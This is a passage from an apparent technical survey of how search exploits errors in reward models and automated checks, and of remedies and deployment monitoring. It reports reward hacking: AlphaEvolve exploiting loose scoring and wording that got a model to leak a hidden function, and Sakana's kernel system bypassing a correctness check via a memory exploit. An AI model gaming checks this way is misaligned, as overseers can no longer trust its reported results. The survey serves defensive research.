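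A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to compute a score. The probe might also be recovering something obvious from the input, so it helps to run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Probing is also limited to concepts that someone has thought to look for. Before the attacks on KataGo, few people would have thought to probe for rings around circular groups.

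Monroe and Chalmers looked for patterns in their 243-million-parameter chess network without choosing concepts in advance. The network uses *attention heads*, components that determine which squares influence the calculation for each square. Most heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a bishop or knight. One always attends to the opponent's queen, and another to squares of the same colour. These patterns are easy to recognise, but they only show where the network gets its information, not how it uses that information.

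Editing the position gives better evidence. In one game, Black could trap a white rook, and the network gave Black a 40.3% chance of winning. When the researchers removed the white pawn that made the trap work, Black's chance fell to 17.1%, even though Black was now a pawn better off. The evaluation therefore seems to depend on the trap, at least in this position.

### Splitting a score into its parts

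A reward model's single output makes some of this work easier. A language model gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so an auditor first has to decide which of them to explain. In a typical reward model, the last step is

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of final activations, and w and b are fixed numbers learned in training. In a transformer, h is a sum of contributions from the parts of each layer. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the score is therefore a sum too, and each part contributes a definite number of points.

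Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used this to analyse two 8-billion-parameter reward models. In a Skywork model, the last three feed-forward blocks usually contributed most to the difference between a good answer and a bad one. (A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.)

But a large contribution from one part doesn't mean the score depends on it. To test this, one can run the model on the good answer, replace that part's activations with those from the bad answer, and measure how much the score changes. The table shows the top three parts by each measure for one pair of answers, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

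| Largest contribution | Points | Largest effect when replaced | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layer 31 | 5.60 | Feed-forward, layer 0 | 30.31 |
| Feed-forward, layer 30 | 1.90 | Feed-forward, layer 1 | 11.53 |
| Feed-forward, layer 29 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 |

Across all 64 parts, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for the ArmoRM model. This comparison used only three pairs of answers per model. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network can compensate when a late block changes. The two methods also measure different things, because replacing an early part changes the input to everything after it. An auditor who wants to know what would change the score needs the replacement test, which took about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end processor, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions.

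Naming a direction in the activations is also risky. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and added each one to the Skywork model's activations. The "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and the "hedging" direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so the two directions probably share something that neither name describes. In a separate test with only two pairs of texts, the same model gave lower scores to confident wording.

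### Sparse autoencoders

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. A common version computes

z = TopK(W(x − c)) and x̂ = Vz + c.

Here x is the list of activations, and W, V and c are learned. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so z shows which features are active and how strongly. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. It does not take the score into account, so a small error in x̂ along w could change the score a lot. *IR³* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for errors in that direction.

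*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds an autoencoder into the evaluator itself. The model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, converts their activations into features, and computes the score as a sum of the features with learned weights. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of about 65,500 features contribute to any one score. GPT-4o generated names for the features from texts that activated them.

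Some feature names fit their examples well. A feature named for harmful advice had a negative weight, and its examples included instructions for destroying evidence of hacking. A feature named "ethical considerations" had a positive weight, but one of its examples was just a polite offer to answer more questions. The evaluator may be rewarding polite endings, which anyone who read only the name could miss.

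SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model of 8 billion parameters, so a more readable design doesn't have to be less accurate. Its features also gave some control over scoring, since changing the weight of one safety feature raised scores for safe answers to safety questions and barely moved other scores.

Other studies add an autoencoder to an existing evaluator. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one on reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and identified 32 related to safety. They used these features to find training pairs whose labels seemed to work against safety. Removing the worst 4% and retraining raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5.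 Removing 4% at random changed the scores by less than a point. An attacker can also use these features to choose which labels to corrupt.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features to reduce reward models' bias towards formatted text. They wrote 500 answers both with and without Markdown formatting, found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, and set those features to zero. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where style conflicts with quality.

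They saved work by using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original language model. These reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9 of 32, then got much worse, probably because reward training had changed the later layers. Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. But when Nadaf applied the final weights w to each layer of a similar Skywork model, the difference between good and bad answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. The autoencoders may therefore capture surface features such as formatting better than they capture the final judgment.

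*BiasReducer* (2026) points out that an autoencoder doesn't label its features. The method uses rewritten answers to work out what a feature means. For example, it compares longer and shorter versions of an answer to find which direction represents length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from correlations between neurons and unwanted features, then tries to cancel the neurons' effect on the score. Intervening on the neurons matters because correlation alone can mislead.

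In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations and found features that separated high-reward reasoning from low-reward reasoning. Most of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. The final answer was in a box in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Three surface cues, including length and the box, were enough to pick out the high-reward solution in 70% of random pairs. An auditor who finds a "good reasoning" feature should first check whether something as simple as completeness or length explains it.

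### What has been proved about small networks

Formal verification can show that a property holds for every input in some region, rather than only for a sample. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive (the neuron is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). With the on neurons fixed, the network is linear and easy to check. But 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 on-off patterns, about 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out most of them in groups. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a neuron whose input is 2x − 3 is always off, so the verifier can rule out every pattern in which that neuron is on.

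In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, score five possible pieces of advice. For most of the networks, the researchers proved that "no action needed" never gets the best score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to another property, and some checks ran out of time.

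Researchers have also proved properties of learned *stability certificates*. A certificate gives each state of a machine a score that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the machine moves. If these conditions hold, the machine settles at the target. In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a network with a single hidden layer of six neurons as a certificate for a balancing pendulum. They used a solver to search for states that broke the conditions, and added those states to the training data until the solver found none. The proof covers a limited range of states, excludes a tiny area around the target, and assumes the equations for the pendulum are right.

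Later verifiers can handle much larger networks, but mostly for small changes to one input at a time. Reward models are also hard to verify because no formula defines a good essay. Someone could state some narrow properties exactly, such as that no one-token answer to a given question outscores "love", but these are easier to check by trying every token than with a verifier.

### Whether small means auditable

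The single output is an advantage, but it has little to do with size, since a 70-billion-parameter reward model also has one. Scans and replacement tests take less compute on small networks, and it may be possible to prove properties of very small ones.

A small network can still be hard to interpret. In Shannon's formula, a reader can see directly that a queen is worth 9 points. In Stockfish's network, the layers after the first are together not much larger than one of the collision-avoidance networks. Each input also has a plain meaning, such as a knight on a certain square when the king is on another. But the first layer, which holds nearly all the parameters, combines these inputs, and nothing in its training required the combinations to match ideas that players have names for. Compression may make the network harder to interpret, because each neuron has to serve several functions.

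Most reward models are small only in comparison with the largest language models. The Skywork model that Nadaf studied has 32 layers, and training a sparse autoencoder for a single layer takes 8 to 24 hours on a high-end processor. Such models also inherit values from pretraining, which the auditor probably can't examine. Tools for inspecting process reward models, which guide much of the search in maths, are less developed. Nadaf's library, for example, can't yet attribute a score to individual reasoning steps.

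An overseer should therefore ask which questions inspection can answer about the evaluator, and treat most of the findings as hypotheses. For example, if a feature seems to reward polite endings, the overseer can use controlled edits to test whether such endings change the scores, then examine the winners of a full-budget search to see whether they change which candidate wins. A clear preference might rarely affect the choice, while a slight one might decide many close contests.

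## Limiting how far search can exploit the evaluator

An overseer who has found exploitable errors can retrain the evaluator, but the new one will have errors too, so it also helps to change how the system uses the scores. The search can give the scores less weight, discount those that look unreliable, keep more varied candidates, or leave the final choice to a better judge. These changes usually require more computation or give up part of the gain from searching.

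### Searching less, or choosing less strictly

The simplest remedy is to cap the search budget. If the reference judge's scores peak at 64 samples, the system can stop at 64. A cap saves computation, but it misses the good answers that only a larger search would find. The best cap also varies between problems, and a new generator or evaluator can change it.

*Soft best-of-n* still generates n answers but picks one at random, favouring high scores. An answer with score s_i wins with probability

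e^(λs_i) / (e^(λs_1) + … + e^(λs_n)).

When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely to be selected. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ that suits one reward model may not suit another.

Suppose an evaluator gives scores of 3, 2 and 1 to three answers whose true qualities are 5, 10 and 0. It ranks the worst answer last but ranks the mediocre one above the best.

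| λ | Chance that each answer wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 87%, 12%, 2% | 5.5 |
| Very large | 100%, 0%, 0% | 5.0 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing λ or n. It needs a sample of answers scored by both the evaluator and a more trusted judge. HedgeTune converts each evaluator score to a percentile, then looks for the setting where a slightly stronger preference for high scores would stop improving true quality. For soft best-of-n, this is where the percentile and the true quality of the selected answers have zero covariance. In the example above, that happens when λ is almost exactly 1.

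In one simulation, the evaluator was exact except in its top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant worse answers. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also trained 44-million-parameter evaluators on preferences from a larger reward model. In cases where best-of-n's performance rose and then fell, the tuned soft rule reached the peak without the later decline. All the models in these tests were very small.

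The paper's theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as n grows is too general as stated. Suppose the only correct answers are those scoring between the 50th and 95th percentiles and those in the top 0.05%. Accuracy then rises from 45% with one sample to 75% with four, falls to 5% with 100, and rises to 99% with 10,000. HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point, so an overseer should look at the whole curve.

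Soft best-of-n needs a reference judge for calibration, and it only makes exploitation less frequent. At the best setting in the example, it still picks the overrated answer two times out of three.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If exploits tend to be unlike the evaluator's training data, the system can trust scores less when an answer looks unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a second, lightweight network. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator, and its predictions get worse on unfamiliar ones. The system then picks the answer with the highest value of

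score − λ × (prediction error).

Training the second network requires prompts and generated answers, but no labels. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the score, and the two can run in parallel.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best budget and then at 512 answers.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
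|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The paper's text describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with the caution penalty, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points after the peak, compared with almost 8 points without the penalty.

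The second network was trained only on GSM8K. On the other two sets, which include reasoning outside maths, the penalty worked better without the reward model's scores, so the scores evidently did more harm than good. An overseer who saw this pattern should probably replace the evaluator before tuning the penalty.

The second network can also predict the activations too well. The versions that predicted them best gave lower accuracy at 512 answers (78% to 80%) than simpler versions (81% to 82%), probably because they also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers well.

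The penalty on unfamiliar answers can reject a correct answer that takes an unusual approach, and it does nothing about a flaw that is common in the generator's ordinary answers. Some of the gain may also come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which a simple format check might achieve too. In the paper's example of a successful penalty, the rejected answer was wrong, but it also ignored the instructions for presenting the final result.

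### Combining several evaluators

Averaging the scores of several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose J evaluators have errors with the same standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five evaluators reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23%, and averaging infinitely many reduces it by only 29%.

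Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why combining evaluators doesn't remove errors they all share. If every evaluator gives verbose answers two undeserved points, the average includes those points too. Penalizing answers on which the evaluators disagree doesn't help, because they all make the same error. The scores would be the same if verbose answers really were two points better, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. An overseer needs outside evidence, such as an answer key.

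Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the evaluators have to be. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they usually gave the highest score to different ones.

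Groups of five models with different pretraining seeds withstood optimization better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. But some exploits worked on every member of a group. Optimizing for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and optimizing for summary quality made them too long. Pretraining several models is also expensive, which limits how often developers can use groups with different pretraining seeds.

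Preference training fixes only the differences between scores, so two models' scores can differ by a constant, and the minimum or median score across models can be meaningless. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the scores close to zero.

Afrin and Shihab tried every combination of five evaluators on GSM8K, with 32 answers per problem. Compared with single evaluators, the group of five reduced score inflation substantially but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly led to better choices than a plain average. The generator solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the gain might differ with a stronger generator.

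Language models acting as judges also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote got 72.0% right, and the best single judge got 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

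Averaging several evaluators works better against random noise. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators often gave very different scores to correct solutions to the same problem, especially on hard problems. They averaged several evaluators and trained them on less noisy labels that blended rollout results with the evaluator's own predictions for later steps. In a search that always extends the best-scored partial solution, the two changes together raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.4% to 84.7%.

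### Keeping varied partial answers

A beam can fill up with near-copies of one partial solution. If the evaluator overrates one copy, it probably overrates them all, and the search loses its alternatives. Wang and colleagues merged partial solutions that meant the same thing, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". This cut the average number of tokens generated per GSM8K problem from 2,470 to 880, while accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.6%.

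Joo and Klabjan, who showed how errors build up over the steps of a search, propose a selection rule called *maximin*. It chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B√(sum of similarities).

The second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each solution paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the rule calculates it from the PRM's internal activations. B controls how heavily the rule discounts the scores.

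Suppose the search has to keep two of three candidates. Two are practically identical and score 0.90 and 0.88, and the third is unrelated to them and scores 0.80. With B at 0.3, the similar pair gets 1.78 − 0.3√4 = 1.18. The 0.90 candidate and the unrelated one get 1.70 − 0.3√2 = 1.28, so the rule keeps those two.

The penalty is the largest total error the set could have if similar solutions have similar errors. Maximizing the expression therefore selects the set with the highest guaranteed total quality, which is where the name comes from.

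The experiments used two small generators, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, four sets of maths problems and two budgets. Maximin was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings. At the smaller budget, it took 0.27% longer to run than ordinary PRM-guided beam search. Joo and Klabjan report average relative accuracy gains of 17% to 35% over that search, but the printed results show smaller gains, from about 3% to 28% depending on the generator and budget.

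Most of the relative gain comes from AIME, where each set has only 30 problems and a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. This is still a good improvement for almost no extra computation.

Maximin was also less affected by noise. When Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin's changed by 1.4%. The test used 100 problems and gave each candidate independent noise, so it doesn't show how well maximin handles the correlated errors its penalty assumes. If the evaluator overrates several unrelated kinds of bad solution, a varied beam may contain one of each.

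### Letting the search go back

Ordinary beam search can't return to a step it has discarded. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, propose an algorithm called VGB that can undo its steps. It moves at random through the tree of partial answers. At each one, it weighs two kinds of move:

- **Going back one step** has a weight equal to the value model's estimate for the current partial answer.
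- **Going forward to a particular next step** has a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value after it.

Suppose the current partial answer has an estimated value of 0.6, and the generator considers two next steps equally likely. If their estimated values are 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.15 and 0.05 for moving forward and 0.6 for going back, so the algorithm goes back 75% of the time. With an exact value model, the current value would equal the average value of the next steps, and the algorithm would go back half the time. The search therefore tends to go back when the next steps have a lower average estimated value than the current partial answer.

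VGB is designed to sample acceptable answers in the right proportions, not to find the highest-scoring one. A small bias in the evaluator can badly distort those proportions when answers are long. Suppose any string of a's and b's is acceptable, and the evaluator overrates a by 10%. Ordinary step-by-step sampling then writes a about 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,238 a's, while a fair sample would almost never contain more than 5,200.

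Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids this build-up if the value estimates for partial answers are within a fixed factor of the true values and an exact check scores the finished answers. Without the exact check, the guarantee is weaker. The number of steps to finish an answer grows roughly with the cube of its length, or the square if VGB is modified, so long answers can require a lot of computation.

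The experiments were small. On sequences of 32 brackets, VGB had a better combination of accuracy and variety than two standard methods that used a similar number of calls to the generator. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, their lengths were closer to the target mix. Their data types were slightly further from it, but that difference was within the margin of error. These results don't show how well VGB would work on long mathematical arguments.

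### Evaluators that reason before scoring

A better evaluator would reduce the need for these precautions. ThinkPRM, an evaluator from *Process Reward Models That Think* by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), explains its verdicts in writing. To train it, the researchers had a reasoning model check solutions and kept 1,000 checks in which every verdict matched the human label for that step. These contained about 8,000 labels, roughly 1% of the number they used to train a conventional PRM built on the same language model.

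Both evaluators had trained only on maths, but ThinkPRM carried over better to new subjects. It beat the conventional PRM by 8% on 86 physics questions and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems, which amounts to about seven questions and nine problems. In beam search on MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat its conventional counterpart by about 5 points, and averaging four checks per solution added another 5.

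Without this training, the same language models were poor evaluators when the researchers asked them to check solutions. They sometimes repeated the same reasoning or tried to solve the problem themselves, and changing a few words of the instructions could shift their F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

Khalifa and colleagues describe three weaknesses of ThinkPRM. Its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so the best candidates are hard to tell apart. After marking one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps wrong too. Its written checks also require extra computation. These tests used ordinary generators, so they don't show how ThinkPRM would perform against a generator trained to fool it.

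### A second check before acceptance

A system can keep its fast evaluator to guide the search and use a slower, more reliable check on the top-scoring options. If each check takes 100 times as much compute as a score, checking the top five of 1,000 options adds only 50% to the compute used for scoring.

If the second check is exact, such as a proof checker, the system never accepts an option that fails it. The learned evaluator's errors can then only waste effort or make the search miss a solution. VGB's strongest guarantee applies to this arrangement.

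An inexact second check helps most if its errors are independent of the first evaluator's. Suppose each of them wrongly passes a share p of bad options, and r is the correlation between these errors. The share of bad options that pass both is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

| Correlation | Pass both, if each passes 10% | Pass both, if each passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 0.40% |
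| 0.7 | 7.3% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The correlation of 0.39 is the average Kohli found between language-model judges, though on a different task. With that correlation, adding a second check cuts a 1% error rate only 2.5-fold, compared with a hundredfold if the two checks were independent. For rare errors, making the checks more independent therefore helps much more than making each one slightly more accurate.

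Search makes the correlation between the two checks' errors more important, because the bad options that reach the second check have already passed the first evaluator. Suppose 20% of a search's winners are bad, and the second check accepts 95% of the good ones. If it accepts 10% of the bad ones, 2.6% of accepted options are bad. In the 10% column of the table, a correlation of 0.39 means that 45% of the bad options that pass the first evaluator also pass the second check, so 10.6% of accepted options would be bad.

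If the system responds to a rejection by trying the next candidate until one passes, the search can exploit the second check's errors as well. On a problem with no good candidates, a check that wrongly passes 10% of bad ones would accept at least one of ten about 65% of the time, even if its errors are independent. It is safer for the system to stop after a few attempts and either return no answer or ask a person.

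To save money, a designer might call the second check only when evaluators disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) mentions a system that runs a symbolic logic program when a panel of five models splits three to two. The logic program is a promising second check because it uses a different kind of evidence, but this trigger misses errors the whole panel shares. Kohli's nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and about 29 of those labels were wrong. A designer could estimate how often a panel is unanimously wrong by sending a random sample of its unanimous decisions to the second check.

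### Matching the remedy to the error

The right remedy depends on what kind of error the search exploits.

| Kind of error | How to recognise it | Remedies that suit it | Remedies that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equally good answers, or paraphrases of one answer, get very different scores | Averaging evaluators or repeated verdicts; keeping more partial answers | A penalty for unfamiliarity, if the answers are ordinary |
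| Systematic | The same flaw keeps winning, and evaluators agree with each other but not with the reference judge | An exact check or one based on different evidence; corrected training data; a lower budget in the meantime | Averaging similar evaluators; penalizing disagreement |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors are concentrated in answers or problems unlike the training data | The caution penalty; an evaluator that carries over better to new subjects; referral to a person | More training data of the same kind |

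A real evaluator will usually have all three kinds of error, so it makes sense to combine remedies. A system for maths could keep varied partial solutions during the search, average two evaluators' scores at the end, and check the final answer by substitution where possible. For essays, it matters more to limit the amount of search and have people review a sample of the selected essays.

Retraining the evaluator on bad options that won the search also helps with systematic errors, though in Go new attacks still succeeded after nine rounds. Any remedy changes which options win, so each one needs a new full-budget test.

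## Following errors through deployment and retraining

A full-budget test shows how a system performs on one set of problems at one time. Once the system is in use, people bring new kinds of problems and developers update its parts, so the evaluator can start to fail in ways that didn't show up in the test. If the developers also train the generator on the options the evaluator scored highest, the generator can learn the evaluator's errors and keep repeating them after the evaluator is replaced.

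### Signs of exploitation in a running system

A running system rarely has a reference judge for every output, but its logs and a little human review can still reveal exploitation.

One sign is that scores rise while spot-check results stay flat. Rising scores alone are weak evidence of improvement, since a larger search budget always raises them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies this gap in agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve a measured score. The researchers also test the code on realistic tasks withheld from the agents. An overseer can similarly keep some problems out of all training and tuning.

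Another warning sign is that winners are more alike than random candidates from the same pools. If a stock phrase appears in 2% of candidates and 40% of winners, the evaluator gives higher scores to the phrase or to something that goes with it. This can be harmless, since correct maths solutions tend to share features such as a clearly stated answer, so someone has to read the winners to check whether it is.

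The search may also favour candidates unlike the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. An overseer can rank all candidates by how unusual they are, for example with the prediction-error network from *From Curiosity to Caution*. If far more than 5% of the selected candidates come from the most unusual 5%, the search may be exploiting the evaluator's errors on unusual candidates.

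Finally, some scores are implausibly high. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors, includes a guideline for checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. Learned scores have no physical limit to check them against, but an overseer can flag any winner whose lead over the median of its pool is much larger than the leads seen in testing.

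### A weekly spot check

Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions a day, and the full-budget test found that 2% of winners were bad. Each week, reviewers could read 100 winners:

- 50 chosen at random from all winners
- 25 chosen at random from the 0.5% with the largest leads over their pools
- 25 chosen at random from the 0.5% least like the evaluator's training data.

At five minutes each, this takes about eight hours.

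The first group tracks the overall failure rate. If that rate is 2%, the group should contain about one bad winner, so the overseer could investigate whenever it contains four or more.

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm in any week | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1.8% | 56 weeks |
| 5% | 24% | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 75% | 1.3 weeks |

A random sample of all winners is much worse at finding rare failures than a sample of those with the largest leads. If one winner in 1,000 exploits the evaluator, 50 random winners will include such a case in only 5% of weeks. The week's 70,000 winners contain about 70 such cases. If half of them are among the 350 winners with the largest leads, they make up a tenth of that group, and a random sample of 25 from the group will include at least one about 93% of the time.

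The two targeted groups can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, so their results need a separate record. A weekly check is too slow after a change to the generator, evaluator, budget or selection rule, so it makes sense to review 300 winners before the new version reaches everyone.

### Searches that exploited loose checks

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs and a piece of code to score them. The best programs become the starting points for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 maths problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved several, but the search also exploited flaws in the scoring, which the paper calls a "cheating phenomenon".

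In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The scoring code approximated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and got an impossibly high score. Mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411, so anyone who knew the limit could tell that a higher score was false. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to simple step functions, which worked well on related problems.

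A check can also be exact but too narrow. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers asked for a method that worked on grids of any size but scored it only on perfect-square sizes. One resulting program was optimal for every perfect-square size but inconsistent for other sizes.

In a third experiment, the search exploited a language model. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identified a hidden function, and these programs could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap model that had access to the function. The researchers had instructed the model not to reveal the function, but the programs eventually used wordings that got it to do so. For example, the model would restate the function before discussing whether it was periodic. Restricting the replies to "yes" or "no" stopped the leak, but many of the replies were wrong.

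Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels (small programs for graphics processors), is a better-known case. In February 2025, the company reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks by a median of 1.52 times, and some operations by at least 50 times. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined individual kernels and found that some results were bogus. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

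*Kevin* (2025), which describes another kernel-writing model, explains a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana AI had used. The test ran a trusted program and then immediately ran the new kernel. The new kernel could receive the memory that still held the trusted program's answer, so a kernel that calculated only part of the answer could pass. Running the new kernel first fixed the bug.

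The measured speedups were still unreliable after one bug was fixed. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reported results for a newer Sakana AI system on 200 KernelBench tasks. More than 80 of the tasks had design flaws, such as comparing the kernel with needlessly slow code or having outputs that hardly varied. The average speedup was 3.13 times across all tasks, but 1.49 times without the flawed ones. One kernel produced correct output 124 times faster, partly because its task included a calculation that always gives 1, which the kernel replaced with the number 1.

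Reviewing the winners can catch such cases. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes such a review of Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers examined the fastest kernel that had passed the tests. If it gamed the benchmark or only called existing library functions, they rejected it and examined the next fastest.

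These evaluators were mainly code, so not everything carries over to learned ones. A bug in code often has a definite fix, such as changing the order in which two programs run, but a reward model's error has no single line to correct, and retraining may move it elsewhere. In both cases, though, the search keeps whatever scores well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward models and pass-or-fail checks as having the same problem, since both compress many things people value into one simple signal.

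### An image search that overfits its scorer

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, so different noise gives a different image. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), Ma, Tong and colleagues generated about 96 images for each of 200 prompts and kept the one that a learned evaluator ranked highest. They compared three evaluators and a combination that averaged their rankings, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can assess images, as a neutral grader.

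| Score used to choose | Visual appeal | Match to the prompt | Neutral grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| Visual appeal | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| Match to the prompt | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward (general preference) | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.09 |
| Combination | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either visual appeal or match to the prompt made them slightly worse on the other measure. Ma and colleagues call this *verifier hacking*. The damage was mild, since the neutral grader still rated the selected images above unselected ones. It was worse on a test of whether images followed detailed instructions, where choosing by visual appeal lowered the score for textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74.

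In a separate experiment, two image classifiers selected pictures of named objects. As the search budget grew, the selected pictures became less varied. Each classifier scored one picture at a time, so the scores did not reward variety. Methods that made small changes to existing noise partly avoided this loss. Reviewers checking one selected picture at a time would have missed the loss of variety, so they should also compare selected pictures side by side.

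*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) also found that searches using a different type of image generator overfit to their scorers' biases. The searches exploited these biases least when the scorer was ImageReward or a larger vision-language model.

Search doesn't change the generator, so the images it selects are ones the generator could have produced without it. Ma and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found that extensive training on the same kinds of score can make a generator collapse into a single high-scoring style. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) proposes using images from search that fool a scorer to help train a better one, and using good images to train the generator. The second use creates a retraining loop.

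### How the evaluator's preferences become the generator's habits

A typical retraining loop has four steps:

1. The generator proposes options for many problems.
2. The search selects some of them by score.
3. Developers train the generator to produce options like the selected ones, and often retrain the evaluator too.
4. The updated parts run the next search.

In AlphaZero's self-play training, the policy network learns to imitate the search, which is how AlphaZero keeps much of its strength when search is switched off. If the value network overrates a position, the search more often visits moves that lead to it, and the policy network learns to suggest those moves.

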